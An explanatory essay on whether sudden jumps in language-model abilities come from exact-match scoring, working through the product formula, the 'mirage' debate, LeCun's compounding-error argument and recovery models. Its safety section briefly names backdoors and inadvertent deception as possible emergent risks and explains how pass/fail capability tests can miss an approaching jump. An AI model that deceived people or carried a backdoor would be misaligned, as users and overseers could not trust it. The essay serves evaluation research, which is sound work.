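# Long outputs and all-or-nothing success: does needing many correct tokens make AI capability jump?

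## Tokens, scores and the claim in dispute

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers improve them partly by scaling them up, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Many abilities improve gradually with scale, but some seem to appear suddenly. For example, small models almost always fail to add three-digit numbers, while a much larger model of the same family usually succeeds.

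Researchers disagree about what causes such a jump. Something may change abruptly inside the model, or the model may improve gradually and the jump may come from the scoring, since many tests give credit only for an answer that is entirely correct. A model writes a long answer in many small pieces, called tokens, so a slightly lower error rate on each token can greatly raise the chance that all of them are right.

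### How a model writes an answer

Language models generate text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 75-word answer is roughly 100 tokens long. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, also generate tokens that the user never sees, so the visible answer may be only the end of a much longer output.

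A lot of this debate concerns arithmetic, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Some model families (PaLM, early Llama, Qwen) give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and recent open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026). The number 9724 is four tokens in the first group and two in the second, so the answer to the same sum can be longer for one model than for another.

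A language model generates text one token at a time. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. It may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Either way, if the answer is a number and its second digit is wrong, the model predicts the third digit from text that includes the error. The model can write a correction later only if the answer's format leaves room for one.

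The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Per-token accuracy is the probability that the next token is right, given that everything before it is right. If it is p at every position, an answer of L tokens is fully right with probability p^L (the product formula). For p = 0.9 and L = 20, this is about 12 percent.

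### Loss and its smooth fall

Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over all positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. When the loss is computed, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, even where its own guess was wrong, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. Per-token accuracy is also conditional on the preceding tokens being correct.

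Loss falls with scale roughly as a power law. Each time the size of the model is multiplied by a given factor, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same proportion. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this finding has been influential because the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested such predictions by fitting two curves to 221 training runs with at most 4 billion parameters and using them to predict the loss of 24 larger models. The better curve missed by 0.79 percent on average and the other by 1.34 percent.

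The regularity has limits. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the power law implies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found estimates from small models unreliable. Still, loss is about the most predictable measure of a language model, which is why the apparent jumps in ability attracted so much attention.

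### One wrong sum under several measures

A model asked to add 4237 and 5487 might write 2724 instead of the correct answer, 9724. This example comes from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so 2724 gets 0. It would also give 0 to 9725, which is off by one, and to an empty reply.

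Scores on partial-credit measures improve as more of the answer is right. One such measure, token edit distance, is the smallest number of tokens that must be substituted, inserted or deleted to turn the model's answer into the right one, so lower is better. If the right answer is 9724, then 2724 has a distance of 1 because only the first digit needs changing. Berti and colleagues raise this example as an objection, because 2724 is off by 7000 but has the same distance as 9725, which is off by 1.

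The log-probability of the answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, regardless of what the model wrote. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. It is the loss on the right answer with the sign reversed, except that it is summed over the tokens, while the loss is averaged.

The Brier score suits questions with listed options. If a model has to choose between 9724, the correct answer, and 2724, its score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability it assigns to 9724. The all-or-nothing counterpart is the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When the model's probability for 9724 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

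Two hypothetical models, one larger than the other, both write 2724. In the two-option question, the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the larger one gives it 0.45. The probabilities in this example are invented and assume that the models treat each digit as a token.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each right digit in turn | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
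| Exact match (best: 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Token edit distance (best: 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of 9724 (best: 0) | −4.38 | −1.52 |
| Multiple-choice grade (best: 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (best: 0) | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The larger model is much closer to getting the sum right. With sampling, it would write 9724 about 22 percent of the time, against about 1 percent for the smaller model. Neither exact match nor edit distance shows this difference on a single attempt, but both would show it when averaged over enough sums. On a test of only 50 such sums, the smaller model would score zero on exact match about half the time, and a reader could easily conclude that it cannot add at all.

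### The 2022 definition and the 2023 reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's account, performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, two earlier models, did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or its training objective. Then PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. (Other writers use "emergent" more loosely. Among the senses that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) collects is any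 property that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. The dispute over scoring concerns the narrower sense.)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that the reported jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of measure. If per-token error falls smoothly with scale, exact match can make the improvement look like a sudden jump, while a partial-credit measure on the same outputs shows steady improvement. The effect is worse when the test is too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero, or when the graph includes too few large models.

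The reply won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, as AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) notes. The reply's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the emergent abilities that earlier papers had reported, but write that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

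The two camps also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near the floor. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category, and because the loss curves couldn't be used to predict the scale at which scores would jump. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that Jason Wei has since defended all-or-nothing scoring on the grounds that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

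A weak point in the reply is its premise that errors fall smoothly on the particular tokens that make up a task's answers. The well-tested power laws describe loss averaged over all kinds of text, which can behave differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch and went flat again. The average fell smoothly because the loss on different tokens dropped at different times. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who also tested their account on real outputs, but it means that the smoothness of per-token error needs to be checked for each task.

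### Steep, discontinuous, unpredictable

Schaeffer and colleagues split emergence into sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness needs splitting again, which leaves three claims that people often run together.

For long answers, a small gain in per-token accuracy brings a large gain in the share of answers that are fully correct. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, and both sides of the dispute accept it.

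**Success jumps with nothing in between.** If this claim is true, no model would have an intermediate success rate, however finely one varied model size or training length. The claim is hard to establish because models come in few sizes. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested came in four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. When points are that far apart, a steep but continuous curve looks the same as a jump.

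Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* lists first, among the reasons emergence is notable, that **success cannot be predicted from smaller models**. Whether this holds depends on what the forecaster has measured and how they extrapolate. Berti and colleagues cite 2022 figures from Ganguli and colleagues for three-digit addition: 1 percent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. The 8 percent already counts against the claim that there is nothing between failure and success. Extrapolating from the two smaller models, a straight line through accuracy against the logarithm of model size gives about 31 percent for the largest. A straight line through the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes over failures) gives about 99 percent. The first forecast is much too low and the second much too high, and two data points are too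 few to choose between the methods.

Abruptness and unpredictability don't always occur together. Water boils abruptly but at a known temperature, while share prices mostly move in small steps that hardly anyone can predict.

So evidence may settle one claim without settling another. If someone re-scores old answers with a partial-credit measure and finds steady improvement before exact-match scores rose sharply, that counts against a clean break, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when the sharp rise would happen. A successful forecast would show that, though the exact-match curve would be just as steep. Jumps on single-token answers are a separate case, because there is no chain of probabilities to multiply. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in one-step predictions and under continuous measures, so the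 mirage account is "not the full story".

### Why the question matters for safety

Both camps linked sudden abilities to danger. In a section on emergent risks, Wei and colleagues name backdoor vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as behaviors that might appear only in future models. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the worry that larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning". By then, an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories from the technology industry had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, citing "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

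*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the new result as a reason to drop that concern. In it, Schaeffer said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming."

That reassurance requires progress to be predictable as well as continuous, and it requires someone to have measured partial progress on the dangerous task beforehand. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out a long computer intrusion from start to finish, marking each of 30 attempts pass or fail. A model with a true success rate of 2 or 3 percent could easily fail all 30. If the curve is steep, the next model may succeed most of the time, and the developer will have had no warning from the test even though the underlying improvement was continuous.

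## What follows mathematically from needing every token right

### Multiplying the probabilities

Take one problem with a single acceptable answer, a fixed string of L tokens. The last of these is the marker that ends the answer, because a model that writes 97241 has not written 9724. The model samples each token according to its own probabilities. It produces the right answer only if the first token is right, the second is right after a right first token, and so on to the end marker. By the chain rule of probability,

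P(exact match) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

where p_t is the per-token accuracy at position t. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write down the same product for an exact token-by-token match.

The exact-match formula does not require errors on different tokens to be independent, though accounts of it often say it does. Each p_t is already conditional on a correct prefix, and nothing the model does after its first error can affect the score, which is 0 by then. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had no need to assume independence for exact match, an assumption they admit in a footnote is untrue. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning in a proof about chains of checked steps, where the chain rule "gives the product without independence between steps". The edit-distance formula of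 Schaeffer and colleagues, L(1 − p), needs a stronger assumption. It counts errors that follow other errors, so it holds only if the model is as accurate after a mistake as before one.

The real simplification in p^L is using one p for every position and every problem. For a single answer, the geometric mean of the p_t makes the formula exact. It equals e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's mean loss on the answer's tokens, so the probability of an exact match is e^(−Lℓ). The ordinary average overestimates this probability. In the earlier example, the larger model gave the four right digits probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average is 0.75, and 0.75⁴ is 32 percent, while the true product is 22 percent.

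Unlike sampling, greedy decoding produces the same answer every time, so a model's success rate on any one problem is either 0 or 1. It is 1 only if the right token is the most probable one at every position. If a model gives each right token in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, it succeeds 12 percent of the time with sampling and every time with greedy decoding. The larger model in the example does worse with greedy decoding, never succeeding because its most probable first digit is wrong.

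With greedy decoding, accuracy over a whole test is still the product of the p_t if p_t is the share of problems with a correct token at position t, among those that were correct up to that point. But the loss no longer determines that share. On a single problem, a tiny rise in one token's probability can switch the greedy answer from wrong to right, and only averaging over many problems smooths out these jumps.

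### Success and length

With one p throughout, the formula gives these success rates:

| Per-token accuracy | 5 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.003% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

When errors are rare, the chance of getting every token right depends almost entirely on the error rate multiplied by the length, since p^L is close to e^(−L(1−p)). So 100 tokens at 0.99 accuracy each and 1,000 tokens at 0.999 both succeed about 37 percent of the time. Raising p by a tiny percentage raises the chance of success by about L times that percentage.

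One can also fix the success rate and ask how long an answer the model can manage. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the horizon length, H. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives it for steps of work instead of tokens and rounds up to a whole step. For s = 0.5, the horizon is 7 steps at a step accuracy of 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

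Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score on a one-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. As the horizon doubles from one step to sixteen, step accuracy rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent. The formula has no threshold at which growth speeds up, although the paper describes growth as sharp beyond about 80 percent accuracy. The apparent bend comes from plotting a hyperbola on ordinary axes.

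The horizon depends heavily on s, the required chance of a flawless run. At a step accuracy of 0.999, it is 693 steps for a 50 percent chance, about 105 for 90 percent and about 10 for 99 percent. At any step accuracy, the horizon for 99 percent is roughly one sixty-ninth of the horizon for 50 percent. Sinha and colleagues derived the formula as an illustration, assuming constant step accuracy and no self-correction, but their own experiments found that step accuracy changes during a task.

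### From a smooth loss to an apparent jump

Schaeffer and colleagues get from model size to success in two moves. They suppose that the loss on each answer token falls as a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. Per-token accuracy is then e^(−(c/N)^a), and raising it to the power L gives

P(exact match) = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

They stress that their argument doesn't depend on this particular form. The table below uses invented constants, with c at 100 million parameters and a at 0.5.

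| Parameters | Loss per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 4% | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Researchers usually plot success against the logarithm of model size. On such a plot, the 10-token curve lies along the bottom for small models, because 0.005 percent looks like zero and would register as zero on nearly any test. The curve then climbs from 4 to 73 percent as the models grow a hundredfold. Its slope is finite everywhere, and at its steepest, where success is 37 percent, it rises about 42 points per tenfold increase in size. Sparse data makes the rise look more abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and with the table's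 constants, success on a 30-token answer would rise from 3 to 49 percent across that gap.

In the table, the 10-token column is the 1-token column moved down two rows, and the 100-token column is the 10-token column moved down two more. Under this model, a longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis of model size. Brando Miranda, one of the paper's three authors, told AIhub that one should expect sharp jumps even at length 1 and worse ones for longer answers. That is right if the horizontal axis is per-token accuracy, where longer answers give a steeper curve. On a plot against the logarithm of model size, length matters because it moves the flat part of the curve into the range of models that people have tested.

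If the formula held exactly, the rise would also be predictable, because ln(−ln P) would fall in a straight line against ln N. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores allow a rough check. The line through the two smaller models' scores predicts 72 percent for the largest model, much closer to the actual 80 percent than either of the earlier extrapolations. This is weak evidence, because the smallest model's score is rounded to 1 percent, and an unrounded score of 0.5 or 1.5 percent would change the prediction to 81 or 63 percent.

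### Problems of unequal difficulty

A single p also hides differences between problems. Suppose a model's per-token accuracy is 1 on half the problems in a test and 0.8 on the other half. The average is 0.9, and for ten-token answers 0.9¹⁰ is 35 percent. The true success rate is the average of 1 and 0.8¹⁰, which is 55 percent. At 100 tokens, using the average accuracy gives 0.003 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent because the model still solves every easy problem.

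This follows from Jensen's inequality. For L above 1, the function p^L curves upward, so the average of p^L over the problems is at least as large as the Lth power of the average p. Schaeffer and colleagues ignore this difference in their appendix when they replace the average accuracy with the exponential of an average logarithm, a step they acknowledge isn't rigorous.

Uneven accuracy within an answer has the opposite effect, making success less likely than the average accuracy would imply. If every ten-token answer has five tokens with accuracy 1 and five with accuracy 0.8, the success rate is 33 percent, slightly below the 35 percent calculated from the average. The gap can be much larger when the difficulty is concentrated in one part of the answer. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026), an ordinary transformer adding numbers was about equally accurate at all output positions,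 but several recurrent designs fell to 8–10 percent accuracy in the last of four segments of the answer. For a four-digit answer with accuracies of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, calculating from the average gives a success rate of 36 percent, but the actual rate is 10 percent.

Mixing easy and hard problems can also make a model appear to improve during an answer. In the example with p = 1 and p = 0.8, 90 percent of tokens are correct at the first position. At the tenth position, 98 percent are correct among answers with no earlier errors, because most of those answers are to the easy problems. A researcher who pooled the problems might mistake this for a real improvement, even though p stays constant within each problem.

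Repeated attempts can show how a model's chance of success varies across problems. A model with a 50% chance on every problem will solve nearly all of them at least once in 32 tries. If a model instead always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it has the same first-try accuracy but gains nothing from more tries. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with 50 problems for each combination of operation, base and number of digits, and 32 attempts per problem. They found that similar first-try accuracy could go with very different shares of problems solved after repeated attempts.

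### LeCun's argument that long outputs are doomed

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against autoregressive language models, which take each token they have written as input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially toward zero as n grows. LeCun writes in his slides that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign", and he proposes systems that find an output by optimization.

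Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the worry about errors accumulating over long outputs to work from 2006 and 2010 on imitation learning and structured prediction. They note that if each token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 0.86.

LeCun (2025) repeated the argument in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, adding the condition "assuming independence of errors". He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that this was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* By the chain rule, however, the argument doesn't need independence if e is the chance of leaving the correct set at the next token, given that the answer hasn't left it yet. Independence does matter if you estimate e by counting wrong tokens in finished text. Suppose that 100-token answers contain one wrong token on average.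 If errors are independent, 37 percent of the answers have no wrong tokens. If errors come in bursts of ten, about 90 percent have none.

A second objection is that most requests have many good answers. Imagine a reply with ten places where the model chooses evenly between "big" and "large". Each particular wording has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so exact match against one reference would almost always give 0, although all 1,024 replies are fine. Similarly, many different programs pass the same tests. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, handles this by counting an output as successful if it falls within a tolerance of the target, so a paraphrase is not penalized when the tolerance is based on meaning. The objection doesn't apply to LeCun's own formula, because he defined e by the whole set of correct answers. It does apply to estimates of e taken from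 the loss, which also penalizes the model for choosing a different good wording.

The same definition weakens his conclusion because only errors beyond repair count toward e. If a model writes a wrong intermediate result but can still correct it, the text so far is the beginning of some acceptable answer, so it remains in the correct set. As a result, e may be far smaller than the rate at which a model writes something false.

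The remaining assumption the argument depends on is that e stays the same however long the output gets. If the hazard rate at token t is e_t, the chance of success is the product of the terms (1 − e_t). As the output gets longer, this product tends to zero if the hazards add up to infinity, and to something above zero if their sum is finite and none of them equals 1. For hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, success never falls below one half. For hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, success after n tokens is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, though far more slowly than an exponential. Critics therefore have to show that the hazard declines fast enough for its sum to be finite, not just that it declines.

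Majumdar proves a version of LeCun's conclusion under a condition of this kind. If the chance of a fatal error never drops below a fixed ε while the output is still acceptable, and later text cannot undo earlier errors, the probability of success is at most e^(−εL). But the condition is an assumption about models, and we can't determine by algebra whether it holds.

Bachmann and Nagarajan see the compounding argument as a criticism only of how a model is run, and think a program that checked the output and backtracked might still get good answers from the model. They worry more that training fails to teach the right next token at all. Their test case is a graph with several paths leading out from a central node, where the model must write the path to a given goal. Once the first node after the center is written, the model can find every later node by looking up the next link. Training therefore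 rewards the lookup and leaves the model with no good way to choose the first node. With five paths, a model that guesses this node and looks up the rest succeeds 20 percent of the time whether the path has 5 nodes or 50, so its failures don't come from compounding errors.

### Two error rates instead of one

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that only some tokens carry much risk. These key tokens are the ones that depend on distant context or on outside knowledge, such as factual claims and logical operators. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the others. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

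P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest.

Splitting the tokens into key and non-key changes little by itself. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, with an error rate of 0.01, and the rest have an error rate of 0.0001, the chance of getting every token right is 37 percent. The old formula also gives 37 percent when it uses the average error rate of all 1,000 tokens. The difference comes from two further claims, that k grows more slowly than n and that e_non goes to zero as context accumulates. The next table shows how much the result depends on the first claim, assuming 10 key tokens in the first 100, an error rate of 0.05 on key tokens and no errors elsewhere.

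| Growth of key tokens with length | Key tokens in 10,000 | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first 100 tokens | 10 | 60% |
| Logarithmic | 20 | 36% |
| Square root | 100 | 0.6% |
| Proportional | 1,000 | about 10⁻²² |

There is little evidence that k, the number of places where a model can go wrong, grows slowly with output length n. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on long-range context, and they describe the ratio k/n as "small and stable". But if the ratio is stable, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a fully correct output still decays exponentially. They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99 percent with little loss of accuracy, but this concerns how much earlier text a model needs to consult, not k. As they acknowledge, nobody has yet measured k and both error rates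 together on one benchmark, so the decay curves are theoretical rather than fitted to data.

Their follow-up is more careful. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, treat the rates as hazards, conditional on earlier decisions being right, and so drop the assumption of independent errors. They also divide the key tokens into a hard fraction β and an easy remainder:

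P(correct) = (1 − e_hard)^(βk) × (1 − e_easy)^((1−β)k) × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

We can't estimate β from existing catalogues of errors, because they record what kind of error occurred but not how often a model got hard decisions right. The paper acknowledges that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. Much of LeCun's argument therefore still holds if we measure length in hard decisions instead of tokens.

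### A chain with recovery

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests testing LeCun's formula against a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step a process that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. Miranda describes this chain in words, but it is easy to solve. If g_t is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

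g_(t+1) = (1 − e) g_t + r (1 − g_t)

and, for a process that starts on track,

g_t = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^t

With r = 0 this reduces to (1 − e)^t. With any recovery at all, success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of going to zero. For an error rate of 0.01 per step the results are as follows:

| Recovery probability per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
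|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

A recovery rate of one in a thousand barely changes the chance of success over 100 steps but multiplies it by about 2,000 over 1,000 steps. The chain gives the probability that the work is correct at the end, while the product formula gives the probability that nothing ever went wrong. The two are equal when the answer is a bare number graded by exact match, because the format leaves no room for a correction and the recovery rate r is therefore 0.

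The leveling-off also requires every error to be repairable. If one error in a hundred is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, success still decays exponentially. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the half-life is between 7,000 and 8,000 steps, compared with 69 without recovery. So recovery may only delay the outcome LeCun predicts, though for a very long time.

Miranda presents the chain as a hypothesis for systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the language Lean, and offers no measurements. Whether r is large will depend on the task. Majumdar argues that a checker helps most where errors show up close to where they occur, as with an unmatched bracket in code. In a poem, quality may depend on lines that don't exist yet. (Voting among several attempts is another way to lower the effective error rate.)

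### Tokens that count and tokens that don't

All of these formulas need a value for L, and for a reasoning model the choice isn't obvious. Such a model might write 5,000 tokens of working and then a four-token answer. If every token had to be right, a per-token accuracy of 0.999 would give a success rate of 0.7 percent. But the grader looks only at the answer. The correct expression is an average over everything the model might write first:

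P(right answer) = Σ P(working) × P(right answer | working)

The product formula applies to the last factor, where L is 4. Liu and colleagues define success this way, by the final answer extracted from a run, and separately count the total generated tokens to measure the resources used. They also point out that a correct answer doesn't imply correct reasoning. The working may contain false starts, slips the model later fixed, or errors that happened not to matter.

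Extra working tokens can therefore raise the chance of success even though they create more opportunities for error. This changes if the grader also reads the working, as with a written proof, or if all of the output has to function, as with a computer program.

In the simplest case, the final answer just copies a result already reached in the working. If 90 percent of workings reach the right number and copying is nearly perfect, the model succeeds about 90 percent of the time on a 4-digit answer and nearly as often on a 40-digit one. This is like the uneven-difficulty example, with good and bad workings in place of easy and hard problems. If a larger model's success on such a task suddenly rose from 10 to 90 percent, multiplying probabilities over the few tokens of the answer would explain almost none of the rise. The explanation would have to come from the working, where the relevant length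 is the number of steps at which an error would carry through to the final answer.

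## Scoring the same answers with different measures

The product formula shows that steady progress on each token could look like a jump under exact match. To test whether this had happened with real models, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different measures. If the scores jump under one measure and improve steadily under another, the difference must come from the measures.

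### GPT-3's sums and products

The experiment used four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two solved examples. Earlier papers had treated this family's arithmetic as a leading example of emergence, and the public could query the models. All four are long obsolete, but the scoring problem is the same for newer models.

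On answers of four or five digits, exact match gave the familiar picture of low scores for the smaller models and a steep rise at the largest. Token edit distance, applied to the same answers, improved steadily with size. The invented model family used earlier to illustrate the product formula shows why one would expect this. For ten-token answers, it gives:

| Parameters | Wrong tokens out of 10, on average | Exact match |
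|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 2.7 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 73% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% |

By the time exact match reaches 37 percent, the average number of wrong tokens per answer has fallen from six to one, so most of the improvement in edit distance happens while exact match is still low.

Schaeffer and colleagues then went back to scoring by exact match and generated more test problems. On both tasks, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, whose rare successes a small test would easily miss.

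Berti and colleagues object that the graph of these results has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a climb from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gentle. They are right that the climb is still there, but more test problems could not have removed it, because the product formula predicts a steep rise. The results on the extra problems are, however, evidence against the idea that the smaller models lacked the ability altogether.

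As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict. Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit by eye. Berti and colleagues criticize the lack of error bounds and statistical tests, and they see irregularities in the edit-distance curves at several answer lengths. The unit of length is also unclear, because Schaeffer and colleagues count digits in the main argument and tokens in the appendix. GPT-3's tokenizer often puts several digits into one token, so a five-digit sum may be only two or three tokens long.

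A bigger weakness is that most of the rise in exact match occurs between the two largest models, which are far apart in size. Edit distance also improves between them, but four data points can't show whether it improves gradually at the sizes in between.

A 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues describe, has many more data points than earlier work. It uses public test results for 1,186 open models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, even though benchmarks of this kind mostly use ordinary accuracy. The curves were continuous, and some went down as well as up. However, pooling models with different designs and training data could blur a jump that comes at a different size in each family.

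### What edit distance treats as close

Quanta Magazine illustrated the case for partial credit with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. It seems better because it is numerically closer to 378, but edit distance ignores numerical closeness. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are both one edit away from 378. If the right answer is 1000, then 9000 is one edit away and 999 is four edits away. Berti and colleagues make the same kind of complaint about 2724, which is one edit away from 9724.

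This is a good objection to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill, but a weaker objection to how Schaeffer and colleagues used it. Their hypothesis is about the error rate per token, and counting wrong tokens is a natural way to test it. A model that writes 2724 got three of the four digits right, even if the answer is useless to someone who needs the sum.

Another complaint is that the measure was chosen with hindsight. In a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that people had picked accuracy without thinking about scaling, whereas edit distance on tokens was introduced afterwards to remove a known jump. With hindsight, one can find a transformation that straightens any rising curve. Another commenter answered that partial credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing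 gradual progress on most benchmarks. About two and a half years after the paper, a commenter asked what these measures had successfully predicted since. The charge of curve-fitting seems too strong, since edit distance has no adjustable constants, but it is fair to ask for a forecast.

### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

The public could not query most other model families, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable measure.

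"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" calculated an emergence score, devised by BIG-Bench's developers, for each combination of task, measure and model family. The score divides the gap between the best and worst results by a typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence on even one task.

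Berti and colleagues think the cutoff, an emergence score of 100, was too strict. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5. They propose that emergence scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but 8.5 is still too low. This suggests that the formula detects jumps poorly when a model family has only a few sizes.

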